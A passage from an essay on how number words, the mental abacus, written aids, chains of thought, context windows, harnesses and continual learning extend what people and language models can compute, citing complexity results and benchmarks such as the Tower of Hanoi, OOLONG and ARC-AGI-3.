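It is less certain that people can grasp exact quantities without words for them. An earlier study by Peter Gordon found mistakes even on the simple matching task, although Frank and colleagues suspect that the batteries he used as objects rolled on an uneven surface. Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, some people can count further than others. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi report in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* that each person could use numbers exactly only within the range of number words they knew. On simple matching with more than five objects, those who could not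 count far were right only 70 per cent of the time, according to a summary from the Association for Psychological Science (APS). *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which compares three Pirahã studies, also argues that language helps people recognise quantities above three exactly.

Either way, the immediate gain is narrow: number words help with exact quantities but have no obvious effect on memory for faces or routes. Their later effects are much broader, since a society without exact numbers could hardly develop accounting or physics. Those developments took many generations, however, and an experiment with balloons cannot measure them.

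### The abacus in the head

Researchers can use mental abacus training to teach a new representation and then look for wider effects. Children first learn to calculate on a Japanese abacus, where each column of beads stands for one digit. They then learn to picture the abacus and move the beads in their heads. Experts can rival electronic calculators for speed, and some have won international contests at age ten.

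*Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (Barner, Alvarez and colleagues, 2016) describes a randomised trial with 204 children, aged five to seven at the start, at a school for low-income families in Vadodara, India. For three years, the children had three extra hours a week of either abacus training or ordinary mathematics, with half in each group.

At the end, the abacus group was ahead by 0.60 standard deviations on the researchers' own arithmetic test and by 0.24 on a standard calculation test. It was behind by 0.14 on a test of abstract reasoning and ahead by 0.05 on spatial working memory, but neither difference was statistically reliable. Its advantage in verbal working memory was larger, at 0.26, but most of the statistical models showed no effect of training on it. Similarly, the student SF learned to remember 80 digits but did not get better at remembering consonants.

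The size of the arithmetic gain is uncertain. The abacus group was, by chance, ahead on two of the four mathematics tests before the training began. The researchers corrected for this, but they advise caution until someone repeats the trial. A later one-year trial with younger schoolchildren found no significant advantage in calculation, perhaps because a year was too short.

Working memory also limits the mental abacus. Users seem able to picture only three or four columns at a time, about as many as the chunks people can hold in working memory. Children who started with better spatial working memory gained the most from the training, while those below average did about as well as they would have with ordinary lessons. A better representation can therefore let people do more with the same working memory, but those with very little may be unable to use the representation.

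### Paper and computers in place of working memory

A physical abacus does not have this four-column limit, and paper has room for far more. DragonGod and Deutsch both appeal to such aids when they argue that a small working memory does not prevent understanding.

The argument is strongest when people already have a procedure. To multiply two long numbers on paper, a person has to keep in mind only a couple of digits and the amount to carry. Someone who can hold four chunks in mind can also check a 200-page proof, since each line usually depends on a few earlier ones that they can look up. The Pirahã could probably have solved the covered-line task by putting down a pebble for each spool, because then they wouldn't have had to remember the quantity. A universal Turing machine is the extreme case, since it has a small set of fixed rules and does all its working on the tape.

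Someone without the idea of an inductive set could not write out the first-order proof of Boolos's inference, even using every atom in the universe as paper. They would need a different representation, which extra memory would not supply.

Access to outside memory is also slow. Suppose a scientist has written a thousand facts on cards and suspects that two of them together solve her problem. Checking all 499,500 pairs at one second each would take her nearly six days without a break. If the solution combines three facts, there are about 166 million combinations, and checking them would take more than five years. A mind that could hold many of the facts at once might notice the connection directly. A computer could go through the combinations in seconds, but only if she could tell it what a solution would look like.

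Someone who relies on outside memory has to know what to look up. A fact she has learned may come to mind when she meets a related problem. If she has only written it down, she must first suspect that it is relevant, and a search engine is of limited help if she doesn't know the right words. This is why owning a good library doesn't make a beginner an expert. The beginner can learn what is in the books, but that means slowly changing what is in her own memory.

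Two experiments suggest that these limits matter in practice. Participants in Halford's study could not cope with five interacting variables, even though they had the whole bar chart in front of them and so did not have to remember any ratings. In the abacus trial, children who started with better spatial working memory did better even on the tests with a *physical* abacus. Barner and colleagues could not rule out that these children were also ahead in other ways, but we would not expect this result if an outside device fully made up for a small working memory.

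### Checking a proof and grasping it

The *four-colour theorem* says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and having a computer check each one. Another team later reduced the number to 633, still far too many to check comfortably by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced that a proof assistant had verified the entire argument.

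This removed nearly all reasonable doubt that the theorem is true, but it did not give mathematicians a reason they could hold in mind. By 2026 AI systems were also writing proofs that proof assistants could check, which raises the same difficulty. A mathematician can trust such a proof without following it and use the theorem in her own work, which extends what she can prove. But if she does not know why the theorem holds, she may not see which related problems the same idea would solve.

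Sometimes a person can come to understand a proof that had only been checked. The proofs that E found for Boolos's inference are long lists of symbolic steps. Benzmüller and colleagues rewrote one as an informal argument in four parts, built around a few lemmas that are easy to state. People can do this for a proof only if it has such a structure and someone finds it.

In any formal system strong enough for arithmetic, some short theorems have only extremely long proofs. If every theorem had a proof no longer than some computable function of the theorem's own length, a machine could find out whether any statement was a theorem by checking every possible proof up to that limit. It could then solve the halting problem, which no machine can do. Mathematicians can move to a stronger system in which some of these theorems have short proofs, but that system also has short theorems with only extremely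 long proofs.

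## Did written-out reasoning change what language models can compute?

People with pencil and paper can solve problems that they could not solve in their heads. Similarly, a language model can write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, and read them back as it continues toward its answer. Early models did this when users asked. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first *reasoning models*, which write long chains of thought by default.

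### A fixed number of layers

Nearly all language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* updates each list with information from other tokens. All the tokens go through a layer together, so a longer text requires more work in each layer, but the number of layers stays the same.

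This design lets engineers train transformers quickly on huge amounts of text, but *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) shows that it also limits what they can compute. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of simple gates can solve with the same fixed number of layers for inputs of any length. The number of gates may grow with the input, but no faster than some fixed power of its length. The proof assumes that each number inside the model has roughly a few dozen bits at most, with the number of bits growing slowly as the text gets longer. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

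TC⁰ includes sorting and multiplication. It probably leaves out other problems that ordinary computers solve easily, such as finding out whether you can get from one place to another through a network of one-way streets, or what follows from a long list of if–then rules. Nobody has proved this. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that TC⁰ might even contain every problem in P, though most researchers think it doesn't. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of the input's length.

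### Tracking a series of swaps

Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE, and a list gives the pairs of positions to swap. Swapping the first and third gives CBADE, then swapping the second and fifth gives CEADB, and then swapping the first and second gives ECADB. A finite automaton with 120 states, one for each possible order, can follow a list of any length.

A transformer that answers at once has to get from the whole list to the final order in a fixed number of layers. One method is to combine neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combine neighbouring rearrangements, and so on. Each round halves the list, so a thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. However many layers the model has, some list is too long for this method. A 1989 theorem by David Barrington, which Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) cite in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*,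 implies that no other method can avoid the problem if the standard conjectures hold. (With four cups or fewer, the rearrangements have a simpler structure and a fixed number of layers is enough.)

But this limit still allows very long lists. If each round took two layers, a model with 60 layers could handle a billion swaps, so the theorem would not explain why such a model failed on a list of a hundred.

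With a chain of thought, the task becomes easy because the model can write the new order after each swap. Each step needs only the last order and the next swap, so a thousand swaps take a thousand short steps. The written order serves as the automaton's state. All 60 layers run again for every token, so the amount of computation grows with the length of the text.

### How many steps are enough

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it may write. The table gives their results for an input of *n* tokens, with later improvements that Kolaitis and Sengupta describe:

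| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still at most TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Anything a finite automaton can, and anything a Turing machine can in about *n* steps, but nothing that takes a Turing machine much longer than *n*² steps |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can |

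A few reasoning steps add very little to what a model can compute. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) explains why a fixed number of steps keeps a model inside TC⁰. A circuit can work through every possible chain of thought of that length in parallel, then pick the one the model would have written. With 50,000 possible tokens, two steps give 2.5 billion chains, however long the input is. A logarithmic number of steps is only about twenty for an input of a million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not find any problem where it would help.

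Merrill and Sabharwal got the stronger results by showing how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote on the tape and the direction it moved. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to find that position, uses attention to find the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol written then. The transformer can't erase earlier tokens, but the full history is enough to recover what is on the tape.

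If the standard conjectures hold, a transformer with a chain of thought can therefore solve, for inputs of any size, problems that the same transformer could not solve by answering at once. This is a qualitative gain by the possibility test, but the chain can be very long. If a problem takes *n*³ steps for an input of *n* tokens, an input of a thousand tokens needs a chain of a billion.

The construction also requires a small change to the way most transformers rescale their numbers between layers, and it uses an idealised form of attention that divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest. Real models give every token at least a little weight. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with this ordinary attention can also imitate any Turing machine if the chain of thought has no length limit.

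Further increases in the length of reasoning also let transformers solve more problems. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves a counterpart of the *time hierarchy theorem*, which states that Turing machines can solve more problems if they may run for somewhat longer. If a transformer may write at least *n* steps, raising the limit to a slightly higher power, such as from *n* to *n*^1.01, lets transformers solve new problems. Translating transformers into Turing machines and back adds many steps, so translation alone shows only that *n*⁹ steps are better than *n*. To close the gap, Le and colleagues pad inputs with meaningless symbols. If *n*^1.01 steps were no better than *n*, padding would show that *n*^1.02 were no better either, and so on up to *n*⁹, which contradicts the first result. The argument does not identify any of the new problems,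 so they may have no practical use.

Other work finds the minimum number of steps for particular tasks. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that transformers whose attention picks out a single token at a time need at least about *n* steps to tell whether a row contains an even number of 1s, to multiply, or to find a median. A transformer with ordinary attention could in principle do all three without writing anything.

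In practice, chains of thought help most where the theory suggests they should. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that in three models the benefit was concentrated on mathematics and close to zero on two sets of multiple-choice questions, which mostly test knowledge and short inferences. The paper describes the multiple-choice questions as TC⁰ problems. This is loose, because a finite set of exam questions does not belong to any particular class. But it makes sense that writing out steps would help little with questions that only require recalling a fact.

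### What training finds

All these theorems are about whether suitable weights (the numbers that training adjusts) exist. They don't show that training will find such weights, and experiments suggest that it often won't.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with sequences of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. A network that had only learned shortcuts for short sequences would fail this test but could pass the fixed-length test that Voudouris and colleagues used to compare brain-like wirings. The table shows the percentage of output symbols each kind of network got right on five of the tasks, in the best of ten training runs. Guessing would get 50% right.

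| Task | Plain recurrent | Gated recurrent | Recurrent with a stack | Recurrent with a tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s even? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Write a string twice | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Add two binary numbers | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 |
| Multiply two binary numbers | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |

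Adding structured memory made a very large difference, mostly as we would expect from automata theory. Networks with a stack could reverse a string, but only those with a tape could write it twice. Delétang and colleagues looked inside a network with a stack and found that it had learned to put each symbol on the stack until the input ended and then take them off again. Some of the other networks could fit the training examples perfectly, but no amount of extra data or training helped them on the harder tasks. Every network failed at multiplication, even those with extra memory, probably because the usual method takes a number of steps that grows as the square of the input's length, and these networks could take only a fixed number for each symbol.

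The transformers answered without a chain of thought, and they did badly even on the first task, which needs only two states. Part of the reason seems to be that transformers track order by attaching a position code to each token, and sequences longer than 40 included codes that had not appeared in training. Delétang and colleagues note that there might be better weights that their training didn't find.

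We know that some weights solve the even-number task, because the task is in TC⁰ and people have built transformers by hand that do it. But when Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on rows of only eight digits, the networks got between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent of their own training examples right. There are only 256 such rows, so a table could store all the answers. Altabaa and colleagues favour Hahn and Rofin's explanation, which is that the good weights are very isolated because changing any single digit changes the answer. Slightly different weights do no better than guessing, so training, which improves a network by small adjustments, can't detect that a solution is near.

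Better feedback can help. The same small transformers could not learn to tell whether a graph contained a particular link from the final answer alone, but could when the researchers gave them feedback on every link. Reasoning models usually get much less feedback. Their developers rely heavily on *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries many chains of thought and training strengthens those that lead to a reward, often for a correct final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves that this kind of training can teach a transformer to reason in steps, but only with the right training data.

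### Did ability jump when reasoning models arrived?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in June 2024 with 130.0. In September, o1-preview scored 135.9 and o1-mini raised the record to 136.6. In December, o1 scored 142.7.

The first of these rises is larger than the trend would give, but not far outside the range of error. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the record score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after. It rose by between six and seven points in the twelve weeks between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, when the old rate would have given about two points and the new rate about three and a half. The 90 per cent confidence interval for o1-mini's score is five points wide.

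A change in the rate of growth is easier to defend than a single jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and suggested that reasoning models were the cause. Since September 2024, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, while the highest score among models without built-in reasoning has risen by only 6. This is the best evidence that reasoning mattered, but the comparison is not fair, because once reasoning models were ahead, developers had a strong incentive to give them the most computing power and the best data.

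The acceleration may also have started too early for reasoning models to have caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. A forum post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, puts it in February or March and notes that several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend. These dates are uncertain, however. Epoch finds the acceleration in October 2024 when it uses a separate measure from the research group METR, which estimates how long a task AI can complete. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Because the top score did not rise in that time, progress before 2024 may look slower than it was, and any recovery would look like an acceleration.

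The theory also makes it hard to attribute a jump to chain of thought itself. Models could already write out their steps years before o1-preview. In one early experiment, doing so raised a model's score on evaluating polynomials from 8.8 to 20.1 per cent. By Merrill and Sabharwal's results, a 2023 model that wrote its steps on request belonged to the same computational class as o1. If reasoning models did speed up progress, it was probably because reinforcement learning taught them to make good use of an ability that transformers already had.

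Reasoning models also used far more computation for each answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning using the same total number of tokens, so the model without reasoning could make more attempts. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The two did about equally well on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but the reasoning models were ahead on problems from a 2024 competition and further ahead on those from 2025. The newer problems may have needed better reasoning, or the models may have seen fewer of them in training. People did better on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

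Another forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, attributes the faster progress to rapidly increasing spending on reinforcement learning. It predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training makes up a sizeable share of computing costs and spending on it can no longer grow so quickly. To separate the effects of reinforcement learning, computation and data, a laboratory would have to train the same large model several times, changing one of these each time, which would be very expensive.

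Even a clean jump on the index would not establish a difference in kind. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same size as the step from 115 to 130. An average over many tests also doesn't show whether a model can now solve longer problems or only makes fewer mistakes on the ones it could already solve. To find out, researchers have to make the same problem longer and see where the model fails.

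### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

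On the easiest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds scored close to zero on the hardest. Near that level of difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even when given a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2025 might be reaching fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

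*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. Its strongest objection is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the models got zero for not solving it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the use of unsolvable puzzles. This objection does not explain the failures on smaller, solvable puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could usually make only about four correct moves in River Crossing, even though three pairs can cross in eleven.

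Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models' output limits. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks but not thirteen. But Lawsen acknowledged that the limit can't explain the collapse, because most models failed before nine disks. Lawsen suggested instead that the models chose to stop early, and quoted one that had cut its list of moves short to avoid making it too long.

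Small errors could explain more of the collapse in accuracy. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. If a model gets each token right 99.9 per cent of the time, it will write the whole list correctly only about 8 per cent of the time, and with ten disks it will almost never succeed. Accuracy would fall this sharply without any change in the model's understanding. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 moves with ten disks before its first mistake, but fewer than 50 with twelve.

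When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens for a solution of 32,767 moves. Lawsen ran few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models had surely seen. Still, the result separates writing the right procedure from carrying it out, which the original test combined. The models could do the first but needed a computer to do the second reliably.

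The failures are therefore poor evidence of a fundamental barrier. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out from the current position, and by Merrill and Sabharwal's construction some transformer could write out the entire list correctly, but training had not produced one. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model without reasoning made 22 correct moves with seven disks, broke the rules on the next one, and later wrote that it had finished at move 63, which is the number of moves for six disks rather than the 127 needed for seven.

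Altabaa and colleagues later compared answers with and without reasoning on a wider range of tasks. Without reasoning, the five large language models they tested handled the longest inputs, of size 128, on only two kinds of task, both of which involve looking for a single item. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that size, including many that no model had solved without it. It still couldn't reliably add long binary numbers. Addition is well inside TC⁰, so a transformer could in principle do it without writing out any steps.

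## What does more memory do for AI systems?

A chain of thought works as scratch paper for a language model, but the paper has a limited size. The *context window* is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, and it has to hold the user's request, any documents and the model's own reasoning. AI systems also keep information in other places, which developers can enlarge separately:

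| Kind of memory | What it holds | What enlarging it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Facts and methods from training, fixed once the developer releases the model | Improve the model on every kind of task |
| Context window | The text of the current task | Allow longer inputs and longer reasoning |
| Outside files and notes | Anything that the *harness*, the software around the model, saves for it | Remove the limit on length, if the model can find what it needs |
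| Learning after release | Whatever the system keeps from its own experience | Make the system better at a job the longer it does it |

More weights seem to bring broad gains. In 2020 OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, with between 125 million and 175 billion weights, on the same quantity of text. The larger versions did better on average across dozens of tests and learned more from worked examples in the context window. But a model with more weights does more computation for every token it reads or writes, so the extra storage may explain only part of the improvement.

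### Finding one fact and using all of them

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a context window of 272,000 tokens, or roughly 200,000 English words. How much of that it can use depends on the task. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested it on three kinds of problem, with inputs from about 8,000 tokens to about a million.

In the easiest task, the model has to find one phrase or number hidden in unrelated text. In a longer text, it has more to search through but still has to find only that one item. The second task, OOLONG, contains a long list of questions that belong to different categories. The model has to work out the category of nearly every question and combine the results, so doubling the list doubles the work. In the third, OOLONG-Pairs, the model has to list all the pairs of entries that meet some condition, and doubling the list roughly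 quadruples the number of pairs.

GPT-5 almost always found the hidden phrase, but on OOLONG it scored 44 per cent with an input of 131,000 tokens, less than half its window. On OOLONG-Pairs it scored 0.1 out of 100 with 32,000 tokens, less than an eighth of its window. Its scores fell sooner and faster on tasks where the work grew faster with the length of the input.

The result for pairs probably understates GPT-5's ability to relate items, because the answer is a very long list. As with the Tower of Hanoi, a model may have the right method but fail to write out the whole answer. This explanation doesn't apply to OOLONG, where the answer is short.

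A larger window is therefore not the same as a larger working memory. Like the people who read Halford's charts, a model can have all the information in its window and still fail to combine it. Newer models are not always better at this. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor on a long-context reasoning test by the company Artificial Analysis.

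A larger context window helps with inputs that were previously too long to fit, most reliably when the task is to look something up. These tests give no reason to expect any gain on inputs that already fit.

### Letting a model manage its own input

A common way to handle a text that is too long is *compaction*, in which the system summarises the older part and continues with the summary. This works if the details it drops never matter again, but it fails on a task like OOLONG-Pairs, where any entry might form a pair with any other.

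Zhang and colleagues proposed a different design, the *recursive language model*, which keeps the long text out of the window. The harness stores the text in a programming environment and gives the model only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. The model then writes code that searches the text or cuts it into pieces. The code can also call another model, or a copy of the same one, on each piece and save the answers. Only a short excerpt of what the code prints goes back into the window. To sort 5,000 questions into categories, a model could write a few lines of code that make 5,000 calls, each with one question in its window.

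The table compares this design with other ways of using GPT-5. CodeQA contains questions about large collections of computer code, and BrowseComp-Plus contains questions whose answers depend on several documents out of a thousand. The scores are out of 100.

| Method | CodeQA (up to 4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
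| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, no calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, three levels of calls | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents are more than twenty times the length of its context window. Keeping them in a file was enough to fix this, and OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did slightly better than any recursive model. Recursive calls made a large difference only on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, where nearly every part of the text matters.

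The comparison with compaction is somewhat unfair, because Zhang and colleagues saved money by using the much smaller GPT-5-nano to write the summaries, while the recursive models made their calls to GPT-5-mini. On OOLONG-Pairs, the recursive models with one level of calls cost an average of about 33 cents a question, compared with 16 cents for GPT-5 alone. The extra 17 cents or so is a small price for raising the score from almost nothing to 58.

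On LongCoT-mini, a test of long chains of reasoning, the design raised the overall score of the later model GPT-5.2 from 38.7 to 50.6 per cent. The average hides opposite effects:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | As a recursive model | With hints on dividing up the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
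| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did much worse until the researchers told it how to divide up the problems. Some of the gain in chess and logic may come from running code, which is good at checking moves and rules, rather than from better memory.

The design also depends on how well the model can use it. A second model, Qwen3-Coder, scored higher on OOLONG with one level of calls than on its own, but lower with two or three. It often made errors in its code, and further levels of calls spread them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with two other open models and found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, long delays and badly formatted answers. Managing outside memory is a skill held in the model's weights, and training can improve it. Zhang and colleagues raised a small model's scores by a median of 28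 per cent with only 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related design in which a model opens a fresh context for each subproblem and passes only the answer back. The contexts form a stack, and the model reads only the one on top, as in a pushdown automaton. The model in Zhang and colleagues' design can instead read its saved variables in any order, like a tape.

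A better way to access external memory can let a model solve a class of problems it couldn't solve before, even with the same weights and context window. So far, the large gains have been on long inputs and on problems that code can divide into parts.

### One model and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what their actions do and what the goal is, then use what they learn on later levels. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, people can solve all the games. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people.

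In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit organisation that runs the test, published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
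| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to choose which notes to carry forward during a game. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from earlier moves and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

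OpenAI had already shown in July that these features matter. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness handled an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, and once the history passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest messages. Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth as many output tokens. With these changes, Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

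Astra shows the same pattern. On the games it solved with both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast, probably because it remembered the rules and didn't have to keep rediscovering them.

Some other explanations are easy to rule out. Both harnesses used the same weights and games, and neither normally lets the model run its own code. The best-known figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is still 36 points at maximum effort. ARC Prize ran each test only once, but that matters little for a gap this large.

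The effect of memory is harder to separate from the effect of familiarity. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness also puts Astra in a situation unlike its training. A model trained to rely on its own notes might lose much less. ARC Prize and OpenAI also changed two things at once, keeping the reasoning and using compaction, and their figures do not separate the two effects.

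With no reasoning effort, the gap is more than 60 points. If Astra writes no private reasoning at that setting, the harness has none to preserve, so most of the gap would have to come from how the harness handles the rest of the conversation. This might also explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort. Without private reasoning, it may have put more of its thinking into notes, which the harness kept. Repeating the test with each setting changed separately could check this guess.

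Astra kept unusually compact notes, inventing a shorthand for each game. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" stood for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize had seen other models do this less precisely. A better notation lets a model record more in the same space, which may partly explain why Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and Sol only 7.8. In this comparison, changing the model made more difference than changing its memory.

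A lack of memory also cannot explain all the earlier failures, because storing a wrong theory for longer does not correct it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the two models, which scored below half a per cent, often identified what an action did but did not infer a general rule from it, or mistook the game for a familiar one.

Companies have reported even larger gains with other harnesses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores about 30 per cent in the Standard harness. NVIDIA reports 100 per cent with the same model in its own agent system, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports nearly the same score. The Strands system also let the model save files and run programs, so its score does not measure the effect of memory alone.

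A harness can also contain its designer's solution. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a hand-made harness with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the designers knew and zero on an unfamiliar one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to harnesses made for the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use. The Provider Adapter is one of these general settings. It is arguably also closer to the conditions for human players, who could remember what they had been thinking.

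Most of the 36-point gap is therefore probably due to memory in a broad sense, including how well the form of that memory suits the model. But the gain was on games that can take hundreds of moves, and the comparison gives no evidence that Astra became better at problems short enough to finish without forgetting anything.

### Is continual learning the main missing ability?

Getting better at a job over months, or *continual learning*, is a different ability from keeping a conversation going. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks it is the main thing current AI lacks, and in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) he calls its absence a huge bottleneck. He had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, and he argued that large companies had not handed their work over to these models because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of them.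 Unlike an employee, who can remember next month that they misjudged what a client wanted, a language model starts the next conversation with the same weights, however many people have corrected it.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues put a number on the problem in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They used a theory of human mental abilities to score AI systems from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 means artificial general intelligence. Three of the ten abilities concern memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) breaks down those scores, each out of 100:

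| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory for text | 100 | 100 |
| Working memory for sounds | 0 | 0 |
| Working memory for images | 0 | 25 |
| Working memory across these forms | 0 | 50 |
| Storing new information long term | 0 | 0 |
| Recalling stored knowledge fluently | 67 | 67 |
| Recalling it without inventing things | 0 | 0 |

Over two generations, the models improved on images but not on long-term storage. The full marks for text are harder to reconcile with GPT-5's failure on OOLONG-Pairs. The text test may measure whether a model can hold a text in mind, but not whether it can combine everything in it.

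How much the zero matters depends on how the scores are combined. With ten equally weighted parts, a system that cannot store anything new could still reach 90 per cent. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) suggests unequal weights, with 7 per cent for long-term storage, which would raise that maximum to 93. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* also calculates geometric means, which multiply the parts together, so one very low score pulls down the whole. By that method GPT-5's working memory falls from 43.8 to 1.9. Each of these choices depends on a prior opinion about how far other abilities can make up for missing storage, so none can show that storage is the main thing missing.

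Whether an AI system stores anything new between conversations also depends on what counts as part of the system. A harness that saves notes does store something new, even though the model's weights stay the same. The same question arises about a person with a notebook.

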